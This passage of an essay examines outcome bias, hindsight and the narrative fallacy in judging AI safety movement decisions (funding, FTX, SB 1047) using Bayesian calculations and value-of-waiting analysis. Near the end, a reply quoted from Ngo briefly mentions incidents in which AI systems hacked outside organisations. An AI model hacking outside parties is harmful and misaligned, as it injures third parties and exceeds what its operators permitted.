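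Luck can also accumulate. In a study of young Dutch researchers described in The Conversation, those who just qualified for a postdoctoral grant were 50% more likely to become professors than those who just missed it. They didn't publish more in the years after the award, but they won much more funding. AI safety is a small field where funders rely heavily on track records, so something similar probably happens there.

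### What a result can reveal

A bad result is evidence of a bad decision when the reviewer doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey divide the facts about a decision into those only the decision-maker has, those only the reviewer has (including the result), and those they share. If the reviewer has all the decision-maker's facts, the result doesn't help in judging the decision. Otherwise, it is evidence about the missing facts. Someone who knows only that a space shuttle has crashed can reasonably suspect that somebody made a bad decision. The result is more useful as evidence when decision-makers have a motive to mislead people about what they knew.

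The same two researchers returned to the subject in *Judgment by outcomes* (Hershey and Baron, 1992), whose subtitle asks when such judgment is justified. They criticised earlier research for failing to establish that judging by results was a bias at all. Lipshitz (1995), in a reply also called *Judgment by Outcomes*, accused them of a probabilistic version of a fallacy known as affirming the consequent. The ordinary version goes: bad decisions lead to failure, this was a failure, so it was a bad decision. The probabilistic version says that bad decisions usually fail, so a decision that failed was probably bad. That can be right or wrong depending on the numbers, and Bayes' rule shows how:

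P(sound | failure) = P(failure | sound) × P(sound) ÷ [P(failure | sound) × P(sound) + P(failure | unsound) × P(unsound)]

The vertical bar means "given". P(sound) is how confident the reviewer was, before hearing the result, that the decision was sound, perhaps based on how the organisation usually decides. The other inputs are how often sound decisions of this kind fail and how often unsound ones do.

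Here are two cases with invented numbers. In both, the reviewer starts out 70% confident that the decision was sound.

| | Long shot | Safe choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure if sound | 60% | 8% |
| Chance of failure if unsound | 80% | 40% |
| Confidence before the result | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Confidence after a failure | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Confidence after a success | 0.82 | 0.78 |

For the long shot, a failure should lower the reviewer's probability that the decision was good from 0.70 to 0.64, because (0.60 × 0.70) / (0.60 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.42 / 0.66. For the safe choice, it should lower that probability from 0.70 to 0.32 (0.056 / 0.176). A failure should therefore barely change the reviewer's mind about the long shot but reverse the verdict on the safe choice.

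How strongly a failure counts as evidence of a bad decision depends on the ratio between the failure rates of sound and unsound decisions. Sound long shots fail three quarters as often as unsound ones, while sound safe choices fail only a fifth as often. Even a very rare failure is uninformative if it is equally rare for sound and unsound decisions. Post-mortems seldom mention that success can be more informative than failure. The last row shows this for the long shot, where success raises confidence that the decision was sound by 12 points and failure lowers it by only 6. For the safe choice, failure is much more informative than success.

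How a decision failed is usually better evidence of its quality than the fact that it failed. The invented laboratory in the first section could close because its founder fell ill, or because engineers who had never agreed to come didn't turn up. Suppose illness closes 5% of such laboratories however carefully the funder checked. Then learning about the illness leaves the reviewer's probability that the officer made the calls at 0.70. Now suppose missing engineers cause 1% of grants to fail when the officer has made the calls and 20% when she hasn't. Learning about the engineers lowers that probability from 0.70 to about 0.10. A post-mortem that records only that the laboratory closed leaves out most of this evidence.

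Hindsight can bias even a calculation that looks rigorous, because the reviewer chooses the numbers after learning the result. Suppose the long shot fails, and the warning signs now seem so clear that the reviewer decides a sound decision-maker would have failed only 30% of the time instead of 60%. Confidence that the decision was sound then falls to 0.47 instead of 0.64, with no new information about the decision. It would be safer to take the failure rates from similar projects, or to have someone who doesn't yet know the result estimate them.

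The calculation is unnecessary if the file already shows how carefully the officer decided. A bad result is a good reason to review the file, but it should count for much less once the review begins.

### Blame as an incentive

Some people give other reasons for blaming decision-makers for bad results. In a comment on *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article* (2023), a post by the former Alameda employee Ben_West, a user called Jason argued that people would take too many risks if society adored those whose risks succeeded but judged everyone else only on whether the risk had been reasonable beforehand. His reason was that people would get credit for good luck but no blame for bad luck.

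Ideally, praise and shame would depend on a decision's expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value times its probability. But nobody can list all the decisions a person made and put a value on each. Jason argued that judging by results at least keeps a person's average share of praise and shame roughly in line with the quality of their decisions. He accepted that some unlucky people get shame they may not deserve.

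Bengt Holmström's informativeness principle is a related formal argument from economics. As The Conversation explains it, people should reward an imperfect signal of performance to the extent that it is likely to reflect performance. This supports using results in general, but not in the goalpost case, where the result carried no information about the player. Baron and Hershey similarly allow for using results when deciding punishment. It is often hard to find out what someone knew, so the severity of the damage can be a clue to negligence, and a simple rule may also set a clearer precedent.

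I should be careful to separate two things here: a penalty and a verdict.

 

A foundation can cut a programme's budget after a loss to keep everyone careful, without claiming that the programme officer chose badly. But if it then reports the cut as a finding about her judgment, it will mislead later readers.

The problem Jason describes also begins with praise for lucky winners, so a funder could address it by reviewing successes as strictly as failures. His argument depends on nobody being able to inspect the reasoning. The public often can't, but a foundation's board can read the memos and question the staff. Outsiders therefore have a better excuse than insiders for judging by results, and a foundation that keeps its reasons private has little reason to complain when they do.

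The incentive argument is weakest for rare disasters. Suppose a manager makes a choice that carries a 2% chance each year of ruining the organisation (another invented figure). The chance of ten years without a disaster is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so anyone who rewards results will probably praise this manager for a decade. In theory, a large enough penalty in the bad year would balance the praise, but a person can lose only so much money and reputation, and the damage may far exceed that. The AI safety movement is mainly concerned with rare, severe risks, so it has more reason than most to distrust a record free of disasters.

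### Funders who expect to fail

Blaming people for bad results also discourages long shots, which some funders want to encourage. In the 2016 essay *Hits-based Giving*, Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, compared its approach to venture capital, where a few enormous successes pay for many failures. The foundation was willing to support work with more than a 90% chance of failure if the potential benefit was large enough. It also didn't expect to be able to fully justify its choices in writing.

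One failed grant is very weak evidence about whether such a funder's method is sound. Suppose that grants fail 90% of the time when the method is sound and 95% of the time when it isn't. A single failure would lower a reviewer's probability that the method is sound from 0.70 to 0.69, and ten failures in a row would lower it only to 0.58. It would take about thirty failures in a row to provide as much evidence as one failure of the safe choice above.

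A run of results is stronger evidence when the two kinds of funder differ more. The next table uses the earlier long-shot figures, 60% and 80%, on the assumption that a funder's method is either sound for every grant or unsound for every grant.

| Funder's record | Confidence that the method is sound |
|---|---|
| No results yet | 0.70 |
| 1 failure | 0.64 |
| 3 failures | 0.50 |
| 5 failures | 0.36 |
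| 10 failures | 0.12 |
| 8 failures and 2 successes | 0.48 |
| 6 failures and 4 successes | 0.87 |

These figures also assume that the grants succeed or fail independently. If ten grants all relied on the same company keeping its promises, their joint failure should count for much less than ten independent failures, because it may show only that one shared assumption was wrong.

Counting failures also ignores the size of the successes, which the approach depends on. One grant that prevented a catastrophe would outweigh hundreds that achieved nothing. But a catastrophe that doesn't happen leaves little trace, so an AI safety funder may never find out whether one of its grants prevented one.

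The claim "We expected most of our grants to fail" is easy to abuse because it can be equally true of an excellent funder and a terrible one. It becomes testable only if the funder says beforehand roughly what share should succeed, what success would look like and by when. A funder who predicted one success in ten and then had none in forty grants would need to explain the result, because the chance of it was only 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, if the prediction was right. Without such a prediction, no number of failures could count against the funder.

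Another weakness of the comparison with venture capital is that an investor can't lose more than the stake, while a grant can also do harm, for instance by speeding up dangerous research. A commenter on Ben_West's post quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that a venture investor expects 80% or more of investments to go to zero, through fraud or otherwise, and worries more about missing a company like FTX than about having backed it. That attitude makes some sense when only the stake is at risk. Hits-based reasoning can include the harm a grant might do, but the funder has to estimate that harm, and a general tolerance for failure is no substitute. Critics of the 2017 OpenAI grant mostly object to this kind of harm, not to wasted money.

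### SB 1047 and the date of the review

Each decision so far has had one result, which everyone could agree on. Real results keep changing, and SB 1047 is an example. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to publish and follow safety protocols, take reasonable care to avoid causing catastrophic harm, build in a way to shut their models down, and submit to yearly outside audits (Kohler and Klaus, 2024, *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*). The legislature passed the bill in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

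The veto was a defeat for the bill's supporters, but it was weak evidence that backing the bill had been a mistake, since prediction markets the day before had given the bill only about a one-in-three chance of becoming law. Nine days after the veto, Kohler and Klaus wrote that supporters could still make headway if they learned from it. They recommended keeping a mandatory baseline of transparency and diligence, and noted that arguably extraneous provisions in the first draft, such as penalties for perjury, had caused trouble.

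Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by state senator Scott Wiener. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report safety concerns. It took effect in January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, which covers much of the same ground, in December 2025. The state then amended it to follow California's law more closely. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

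Whether backing SB 1047 was a sound decision depends on what its supporters knew in early 2024. The later laws don't change that, even though a reviewer in October 2026 could cite them to describe the bill as the start of a successful campaign.

How much credit SB 1047 deserves for those laws is a separate question, but the fight over it very likely influenced SB 53. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced a new effort to work out better rules. The resulting expert group published its report in June 2025, and Wiener then expanded SB 53 to reflect its recommendations. SB 53 also kept parts of SB 1047, including protection for whistleblowers.

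But SB 53 might have passed without SB 1047. Kohler and Klaus point out that California and many other states had been regulating technology more assertively for years, and that many developers had already agreed voluntarily to test their models. SB 53 is also much weaker than SB 1047, with no mandatory outside audits, no shutdown requirement and no general duty of reasonable care. The known events are consistent with two views of the earlier bill. A critic could say that a bill as modest as SB 53 might have passed in 2024, in which case pursuing SB 1047 delayed legislation by a year. A supporter could reply that SB 53 looked modest only because people remembered SB 1047.

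New York is a weak test, because its legislators had watched California's fight and may have borrowed from it. A state that passed a similar law without paying attention to SB 1047 would be a better comparison, but would be hard to find. The campaign for SB 1047 may also have helped provoke opposition. In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter regulation. They might have organised anyway as AI became a bigger political issue. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, so the outcome could still change.

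Some supporters wrote soon after the veto that they expected to win within the next year or two. That is better evidence than a claim made in 2026 that the defeat was always part of the plan, but it shows only what they expected after losing. To credit them with a deliberate strategy, a reviewer would need a message or memo from before the veto in which they accepted losing the first bill as a step towards passing a later one.

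## How separate failures become a story about urgency

A supporter of SB 1047 can describe its defeat as the first half of a successful campaign, and a critic can blame it on people who wrote the bill badly because they were in a hurry. Both connect agreed facts by adding a motive. Critics do the same with the whole AI safety movement when they attribute the OpenAI grant, the reliance on FTX, the firing of Sam Altman and the veto of SB 1047 to a belief that time was short, although different people made those decisions for different organisations over seven years.

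The essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb named this habit the narrative fallacy in *The Black Swan* (2007). He argued that people can hardly look at a series of facts without adding an explanation, partly because a story is easier to remember than a list. In an example he borrowed from the novelist E. M. Forster, "The king died and then the queen died" is a pair of facts, but adding that the queen died of grief makes it a plot. The plot is easier to remember but less likely to be true, because the queen could have died of many other causes.

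An explanation that fits opposite results equally well doesn't explain either of them. Taleb also recalled an example from the day in December 2003 when news broke that American forces had captured Saddam Hussein. Treasury bonds rose, and a Bloomberg headline attributed the rise to the capture, which might not curb terrorism. Half an hour later bonds were falling, and a second headline attributed the fall to the capture too, because it made risky investments more attractive.

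The philosopher Arthur Danto pointed out a related problem in 1965. Historians describe events in words nobody could have used at the time. The Thirty Years War began in 1618, but no one could have said so that year. Similarly, a charity that relied on FTX in the spring of 2022 had decided to accept money from a very rich donor. If a post-mortem describes this as a decision to rely on FTX "in the months before the collapse", the outcome is already part of the description before anyone judges the decision.

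Danto imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that has happened up to the present. He argued that even this chronicler couldn't tell which events future historians would find important, because that depends on what happens next. The sociologist Duncan Watts told Das, in *Historical significance is extremely difficult to predict*, that the full importance of the storming of the Bastille became apparent only months or years later. Still, within days people were describing it as a legitimate act of popular revolution, so they had some idea of its importance. Watts helped measure how well people can judge the importance of events at the time.

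### Two million diplomatic cables

In *Predicting history* (2019), Risi, Sharma, Watts and two other colleagues tested Danto's claim on 1,952,029 US State Department cables from 1973 to 1979. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, for the official record of American foreign policy. To estimate how important each cable had seemed when it was written, the researchers scored it using 22 labels, such as its secrecy level and whether it needed the attention of the president or secretary of state.

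The score worked well on an easy version of the task, with equal numbers of chosen and unchosen cables. It reached 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the important cables and penalises false alarms. Calling every cable important would earn 0.67. On the full collection, which had 1,132 unchosen cables for each chosen one, the score reached only 0.05.

The researchers also built a stand-in for Danto's chronicler by training a machine-learning model on the text of the cables and the historians' choices for 1973 to 1978. They then used it to predict which cables from 1979 were important.

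| | Cables flagged as important | Flagged cables that historians chose | Chosen cables missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score based on labels from the time | 770 | 17 | 151 |
| Machine-learning model | 200 | 27 | 141 |

The model gave a very low rating to one cable about a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. It looked like routine administration in the 1970s, but scholars now see it as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights.

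The labels were somewhat informative, since a cable flagged by the score was about 42 times as likely as an average one to interest the historians. The model may also have done better than the table suggests, because 83 of its 173 false alarms dealt with the same subjects as its correct picks. The score is only a rough guide to how important diplomats thought a cable was, because they might have marked it secret to protect a source, regardless of its importance. Risi and Sharma concluded that Danto was largely right, but not that history is completely unpredictable.

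Recognizing an important warning is easier in a post-mortem than it was at the time. The writer starts with the warning that turned out to matter, and perhaps one or two others for comparison. The person who received it in 2018 or 2022 had to pick it out from everything else that seemed important that week.

Motives are harder still to establish, because often no document records them. *Predicting The Past* (2026) argues that historians who draw conclusions without direct evidence are making predictions about the past, sometimes without realising it. At least one historian concluded that Britain's unpaid First World War debts to the United States stopped mattering in 1940, as Churchill and Roosevelt became close. The guess was reasonable, but records from both countries later showed that the debts kept causing diplomatic tension for decades. "They rushed because they thought time was short"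 is the same kind of guess unless a document from the time supports it.

### What three retrospectives blame

Much of the material for the urgency story comes from three retrospectives on the movement: Euan McLean's interviews with 17 experts, Richard Ngo's series on the past decade, and *Have we already lost?* (2026). The last is a set of LessWrong posts that opens with a plan many safety researchers were following in 2024.

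| Retrospective | Main complaint | Causes given | Evidence from the time | Role of urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Big Picture AI Safety* | Many complaints, with no consensus | Deference, distrust of governments, conflicts of interest | Very little | None of the main themes; readers add it |
| *What just happened* | Safety researchers advanced AI capabilities more than safety | Deference to prestige, a sense of inevitability, fear | Emails, grant sizes, published statements | One cause among several |
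| *Have we already lost?* | Governance plans failed and the movement came to depend on Anthropic | Naivety, US politics, weak company commitments | Some, but the plan itself is from memory | An assumption of the plan, not the reason given for its failure |

McLean did his interviews between March 2023 and February 2024. *Big Picture AI Safety* explains that he chose people for variety, seniority and how easily he could reach them. He invited several people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did much of the field's early theoretical work, but none took part, and many of his interviewees criticised it. He asked everyone about big mistakes but not about big successes. The interviews are therefore useful as a collection of complaints, but they can't show how often the movement decided well.

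One reader noticed that the criticisms on McLean's list fall into two opposing groups. One group is about the movement being too theoretical, insular, extreme and keen on pausing AI development. The other is about its need to think more independently, keep its distance from the leading companies and take policy more seriously. The reader allowed that someone could consistently hold a few views from each group, but some of the criticisms do conflict directly. Four interviewees thought certain people pushed views that were too extreme or weird, while David Krueger thought people were too scared to say that AI might take over.

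A story about urgency fits both halves. People in a hurry might skip peer review and make alarming claims to the public, or they might take jobs at the leading companies because they could influence the technology soonest there. The story has the same problem as the bond headlines, since one explanation fits very different actions.

The interviewees gave other causes. Some blamed deference to a few famous thinkers. Holly Elmore suspected that people had convinced themselves that the work they found fun was the best way to save the world. Ryan Greenblatt called the movement "just some random group of people" and asked why anyone would expect it to make good decisions.

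One of the complaints is about slowness. Three interviewees said the movement had long underestimated public opinion and policy as ways to reduce risk, and that for years most people in it considered governance a dead end. A commenter replied that the early focus on technical work may have been right at the time, because the first members were so bad at politics that a policy campaign would probably have failed or backfired. The commenter put those members' political ability at perhaps 1.5 standard deviations below average, which would make them worse than about 93% of people. No data support that estimate, but this defence, like Hubinger's, depends on what people could do at the time, not on how much time was left.

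Ngo comes closest to blaming urgency, since he thinks the fear of having too little impact too late narrowed people's vision. He writes more about a habit he calls "jumping down the slippery slope", in which people decide that an outcome is inevitable, conclude that it hardly matters whether they contribute to it, and become one of the main forces behind it. His main example is a 2015 email in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

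This email is good evidence of what Altman wrote before OpenAI existed. It shows he believed that advanced AI was coming and that Google might build it first, but the passage Ngo quotes doesn't include a timeline. One commenter read it as an ambitious man spotting an opportunity. The wording fits that reading too, so even an authentic email from the time can leave the writer's motive unclear.

Some of Ngo's other evidence doesn't fit a story about urgency well. Holden Karnofsky first heard MIRI's arguments about AI risk in 2007, but Open Philanthropy didn't make its first AI safety grant until 2015. Ngo attributes both the delay and the quick series of grants that followed to Karnofsky's reliance on prestigious opinion, and he thinks those grants mostly went to the wrong people. In the second part of *What just happened*, he argues that a "pragmatic" school of safety research helped the three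 leading AI companies push ahead in the name of safety, but this is mainly a criticism of how that school does research.

The replies to Ngo also show how quickly people arguing about the past can run out of documents to cite. Wei Dai, an early participant in the field, objected that Ngo had given too little weight to people simply being bad at strategy. He said that MIRI had planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team. Ngo asked for a source showing that this was still the plan in 2016. Dai offered a plan from around 2013, the lack of any clear retraction he could remember or find until much later, and something a former employee had told him some time after 2016. His claim may be correct, but this is not much evidence for it.

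Ngo says he finds it refreshing to connect specific mistakes to specific failures, after having only a vague sense that things kept going wrong. But a false explanation can bring the same relief. To his credit, he publishes enough detail for readers to build rival explanations, invites them to do so, and has corrected the series as he learned more.

*Have we already lost?* describes a plan with three steps. Researchers would buy time, mainly through companies' voluntary commitments to hold back a model if tests showed it was too dangerous. They would then develop AI systems safe enough to do useful research, and use that research to make much more powerful systems safe. One stated assumption was that people lacked both the time and the ability to solve the technical problems without AI help. The third step received the least thought, and many people hoped to "wing it".

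The second part of *Have we already lost?* attributes what went wrong to weak company commitments, ambitious research that mostly hadn't paid off, a US administration hostile to AI safety, and too much of the movement's talent being in one company. It doesn't list haste as a cause. It includes the pace of AI progress, but as an event that left the plan with less time than it needed. The author does admit to having been naive about governance in 2024.

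Both posts rely partly on memory. The second says that Anthropic pioneered these voluntary commitments in 2024, but the company published its first policy of this kind in September 2023. The error doesn't affect the argument, but it shows how easily even someone who helped write an early proposal for such policies can misremember a date after less than three years.

Readers of both Ngo's series and the 2024 plan questioned who the story was about. A commenter on the plan thought it applied to only one group of researchers, and said that others had deliberately worked to preserve alternatives. One of Ngo's readers asked what people mean by "the alignment community", since the phrase tempts people to treat thousands of individuals as one agent with one set of motives. An urgency story depends on treating them this way, because otherwise a critic has to show that Open Philanthropy's staff in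 2017, OpenAI's board in 2023 and the people who drafted a California bill in 2024 all felt the same pressure and responded to it in the same way.

### Counting only the failures

Even a careful reviewer can reach the wrong answer by reading only the files on failures. Suppose a movement made 60 large decisions, 40 quickly and 20 slowly.

| | Failed | Succeeded | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
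| Fast decisions | 12 | 28 | 40 | 30% |
| Slow decisions | 6 | 14 | 20 | 30% |

Two-thirds of all the decisions were fast, including 12 of the 18 failures and two-thirds of the successes, so speed made no difference to the failure rate. A reviewer who collects only the failures will see that most were fast and could mistake this for strong evidence against speed.

Comparing failure rates avoids this mistake but can lead to another. People often decide fast because they are in a crisis, and crisis decisions tend to go badly at any speed. Suppose instead that half of all crisis decisions fail and a tenth of calm ones do, however long people take. If 30 of the 40 fast decisions were made in a crisis, 15 of those fail, along with 1 of the 10 calm ones, for a failure rate of 40%. If 10 of the 20 slow decisions were made in a crisis, 5 of those fail, along with 1 of the 10 calm ones, for a rate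 of 30%. The fast decisions now fail more often, even though slowing them down would not have prevented any of the failures.

Nobody seems to have made such a count for the AI safety movement, and it would be hard to do. Slow mistakes, such as years of ignoring policy, are easy to leave out because they don't have a date the way a grant does. Some are on record, though. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, later called it a "huge, huge mistake" that people hadn't spent more on the field when it was small, weird and unproven. It isn't clear which years he meant or whom he blamed, but he was complaining that money came too late.

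Successes are just as easy to miss. The third part of *Have we already lost?* lists what had gone better than its author expected, including makeshift safety methods that had kept working on more capable models. It also describes the benefits of a couple of developments that the second part lists as failures, so someone who read only the second part would get a more uniformly negative picture. Fast progress left less time, but it also gave people concrete dangers to point to. Anthropic had absorbed much of the movement's talent, but it had also become competitive with OpenAI, as the 2024 plan required.

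The good news may not last either. A few months after that list appeared, a reader told Ngo that technical safety work had become surprisingly good. Ngo replied that this seemed bizarre after a series of incidents in which AI systems had hacked outside organisations.

### What an urgency explanation has to show

An urgency explanation makes three claims, and a critic needs evidence for each.

Urgency can explain a decision only if the people who made it believed then that little time was left. Membership of the AI safety movement doesn't establish this, because its members have disagreed widely about how much time is left. Daniel Filan told McLean that human-level AI might arrive within ten years, but suggested an upper limit of about a hundred. Somebody with a range that wide may feel no great hurry. A message or forecast from before the decision would be much better evidence than the person's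 reputation.

The belief must also have shortened their deliberation, so that they gathered less information, consulted fewer people or considered fewer options than they would have if they had expected AI to take longer. A deadline from another source doesn't count. The officers in the first section had a week because of a lease and some job offers, and the careless one signed with three days to spare. Even if she was convinced that AI would transform the world within five years, she skipped the phone calls because she liked the founder.

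Finally, blaming urgency for a choice assumes that more time would probably have changed it. Extra time helps only if people use it to learn something, and whether the delay would be worthwhile is a separate question. Some movement leaders first heard warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried in 2018 and were still working with him in 2022, so another month would hardly have helped. Likewise, if Ngo is right that early funders deferred to prestigious institutions, a longer process might only have led them to consult more people at those institutions.

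Urgency looks like a stronger explanation in the case of an organisation that doubled its staff on the promise of FTX money. Its director may have believed that AI was close, and for that reason hired at once without looking for a second donor. Another six months might have been enough to find one. These claims are all plausible, and emails or board minutes could support or refute them.

The explanation needs all three claims to be true, so it can't be more likely than the least likely of them. Suppose a reviewer gives the first claim a 70% chance, the second a 70% chance if the first is true, and the third a 70% chance if the first two are. The whole explanation then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. But each claim sounds convincing on its own, and together they make a better story, so people find the explanation easier to believe even though each added claim makes it less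 likely to be true, as with the queen's grief.

### The best case for blaming urgency

People who blame urgency can reasonably reply to critics that one cause can produce opposite mistakes. Fear may make a driver brake too hard or swerve into the next lane. Similarly, a belief that time was short could have pushed one person into protest and another into a job at an AI company. But people who make this argument need to find some other pattern that urgency predicts, because they can't identify urgency from the type of mistake alone.

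Psychological research offers some support for this. In experiments by Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1988), people with less than half a minute to choose between gambles looked at less of the information and concentrated on what seemed most important. Kruglanski and Freund (1983) found that people under time pressure relied more on first impressions and stereotypes. If something similar happens over weeks, a hurried funder might put too much weight on a good first meeting or a famous name. Urgency could then contribute to the deference that Ngo describes, and both explanations could be true.

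But choosing a gamble under time pressure is very different from spending six weeks on a grant, which leaves time to sleep on the decision, call a critic and change your mind. Shortcuts also aren't always a mistake. Payne and his colleagues concluded from computer simulations that simple rules can beat a careful analysis left unfinished when time is short.

Studies of companies are closer to the decisions at issue here, but their findings are mixed. *The Speed Trap* (2002), by Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning, follows an internet start-up and describes how its emphasis on fast decisions increased the pressure to make the next ones fast too. In *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989), Eisenhardt studied eight computer firms and found that the fast decision-makers used more information and considered more alternatives than the slow ones. The fast firms also performed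 better. Eight firms is a very small sample, and executives at a successful company may remember their decisions as more thorough than they were. Still, her result is a reason not to assume that a quick decision was careless.

None of this research tests how decisions are affected by a belief that AI may transform the world in five or ten years. Such a belief doesn't set a deadline for a particular meeting, but it may affect decisions much earlier, when people choose which options are worth discussing. The urgency explanation is therefore strongest when applied to strategy. The 2024 plan was based on the assumption that there was no time to solve the technical problems without AI help, which ruled out decades of theoretical work before anyone compared it with the alternatives. If the planners had expected advanced AI in 2070, they would very probably have planned differently.

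That is a good argument that urgency shaped the choice, but it doesn't show that the choice was wrong. *Have we already lost?* describes AI in early 2026 as advancing fast enough that almost complete automation of coding by 2028 was a real possibility. If so, the planners were right to think time was short, and a plan that needed fifty years would have failed as well. A critic who blames their urgency has to show either that they had good reason to expect more time or that there was a better plan for the time they had. The assumption also included a lack of ability, which might have led them to rely on AI help however much time they expected to have.

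The most useful evidence would come from comparing people whose beliefs differed. If funders who expected advanced AI within ten years made worse decisions than similar funders who expected it in fifty, urgency would be a plausible cause. The same would be true if one funder's decisions got worse each time its forecasts shortened. *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggests why this comparison may be difficult. It includes a friend's remark that talk of the threat from AI is like a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but is really repeating. The author guesses that in 2028 people will concede that they were a little early but still insist that human-level AI is close. If the alarm really has been that constant, it was present when the movement made its good decisions as well as its bad ones, so it can't explain the difference between them.

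## How to tell a rushed decision from a reasonable bet

People rush a decision when they make it before gathering information or advice that was worth waiting for. A belief that time is short can make them decide in five minutes, but they aren't rushing if nothing they could learn in the next month would change their minds. They can also rush a decision that takes a year, if they never make the one phone call that mattered. A reasonable bet is a choice that could fail but was at least as good as its alternatives, given what people could know at the time. To tell the two apart, a reviewer has to estimate what waiting would have been worth.

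### The value of waiting

Suppose a funder sees an opportunity with a 60% chance of gaining 10 units of value and a 40% chance of losing 10. Acting now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. The funder could instead spend a month finding out whether it would gain or lose, and go ahead only if it would gain. If the opportunity is certain to last the month, waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the funder avoids the possible loss. If the opportunity has a probability q of lapsing during the month, the expected value of waiting is 6(1 − q).

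Acting now is better only if 2 is greater than 6(1 − q), which happens when q is above two-thirds. A funder who sees an even chance of losing the opportunity should still wait, because waiting is then worth 3.

The two-thirds threshold comes from these particular numbers. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Value of acting now | Value of waiting if the opportunity can't lapse | Act now only if the chance of a lapse is above |
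|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 | 67% |
| A bad result costs 3 instead of 10 | 4.8 | 6 | 20% |
| The chance of a good result is 90% instead of 60% | 8 | 9 | 11% |
| The enquiry catches only half of the bad cases | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| A bad result costs 20 instead of 10 | −2 | 6 | No chance is high enough |

When a bad result means a loss of only 3, a fairly weak deadline justifies acting at once. A funder can sometimes keep the loss that small, for instance by paying in monthly instalments and stopping after the first bad report. When a bad result means a loss of 20, acting without enquiry is worse than doing nothing, so no deadline can justify it. If a month of questions would have revealed nothing, any risk of losing the opportunity is a good enough reason to go ahead.

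Beliefs about AI timelines (how soon very powerful AI will arrive) have little effect on q when an enquiry is short. If a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that advanced AI will make a grant pointless within five years, with the same risk each month, the monthly risk is about 1.1%. If the funder thinks there is a 50% chance within one year, the monthly risk is 5.6%. Both figures are below every threshold in the table, so a funder with either belief would need some nearer deadline to justify skipping a month of checks, such as ringing a referee. Belief in short timelines can still be a good reason to reject slow plans. A funder with the five-year belief, for example, has an even chance of running out of time before a five-year research programme ends.

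This calculation leaves out some drawbacks of delay. Staff who spend a month on one enquiry can't spend it on anything else, some opportunities lose value gradually without disappearing, and a funder that makes forty grants a year can't investigate each for a month. The calculation also depends on guesses about what an enquiry would have found, and hindsight makes people overestimate this, as it does in arguments about who should have caught the fraud at FTX.

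### Was time short, and was the choice sensible?

People often defend a hurried choice by saying there was no time. A reviewer should check whether the decision-makers had good reason to believe this and, separately, whether they acted sensibly given that belief.

Suppose an advocacy group learns from a legislature's published calendar that it has nine days left to propose amendments to a bill. It submits a text that no lawyer has read, although its own lawyer could have read it in two days. The group made a poor choice, even though it had good evidence for the deadline.

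Suppose another group hears from one acquaintance that a company will release a dangerous model on Monday. The group knows a journalist who could check the story in an hour, but nobody calls her. The group spends the weekend consulting the best experts it can reach, compares a public letter with a private warning, and sends the warning because it would do less damage if the story were wrong. Those steps are sensible for people who think they have two days, but the group made a mistake in believing the rumour so easily.

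Concluding that "they panicked" would help neither group, because they need different advice. The advocacy group has to learn to use the days available to it, and the other group has to learn to check claims about how much time it has.

A reviewer has to judge both the belief and the choice by what the group knew at the time. The group was careless even if the model does appear on Monday, and the model's absence alone wouldn't show that the group was gullible. The choice also has to fit the level of confidence. Someone who sees a 30% chance of advanced AI within ten years has a reason to prepare for it, but also has a 70% chance of still needing savings, a reputation and friends after that. Acting as if the 30% were a certainty wouldn't be sensible, even if the estimate was fair.

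### Signs of rush

Reviewers can seldom recover the probabilities that people had in mind. They can usually find out something about how those people went about deciding:

- **Options:** whether anyone seriously compared the choice with an alternative, including a smaller version of it or doing nothing.
- **Missing facts:** whether they could have learned something important before the deadline by reading a document or making a call, and whether any likely answer would have changed the choice.
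- **Dissent:** whether someone who was free to object heard the plan while it could still change.
- **Reversible steps:** whether they considered a trial, a partial payment or a suspension before doing something harder to undo.
- **Plans for failure:** whether they had worked out who would do what if the choice went badly.
- **The deadline:** who set it, whether anyone asked for more time, and what would have happened the day after it passed.

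Of these signs, missing facts come closest to the definition of a rushed decision. The others are more indirect. Experienced people may compare options in their heads, and a cautious organisation can produce a long options paper to justify a decision it had already made. Almost any file has gaps, and people look harder for them after a failure. It helps to go through the same list for a decision the same people made that turned out well.

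### A good price and a bad process

When shareholders sue a company's directors over a bad decision, judges have to assess that decision after the fact. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, judges start from the business judgment rule, a presumption that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Anyone challenging the decision has to rebut that presumption. As a law firm explains in *Delaware’s Business Judgment Rule*, courts focus on whether the process was reasonable and avoid second-guessing the decision itself. Careful directors are therefore fairly safe from liability even if the result is terrible.

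The Delaware Supreme Court's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) shows that a good sale price doesn't protect careless directors. The case concerned Trans Union, a company that leased out railway cars. In a July 1980 forecast, its managers told the board that "we have sufficient time to fully develop our course of action", and they didn't list a sale among the options. In September the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, who was approaching retirement, privately proposed a sale to the investor Jay Pritzker at $55 a share, when the market price was about $38. Van Gorkom had chosen $55 by working out what a buyer could afford to borrow, without valuing the company.

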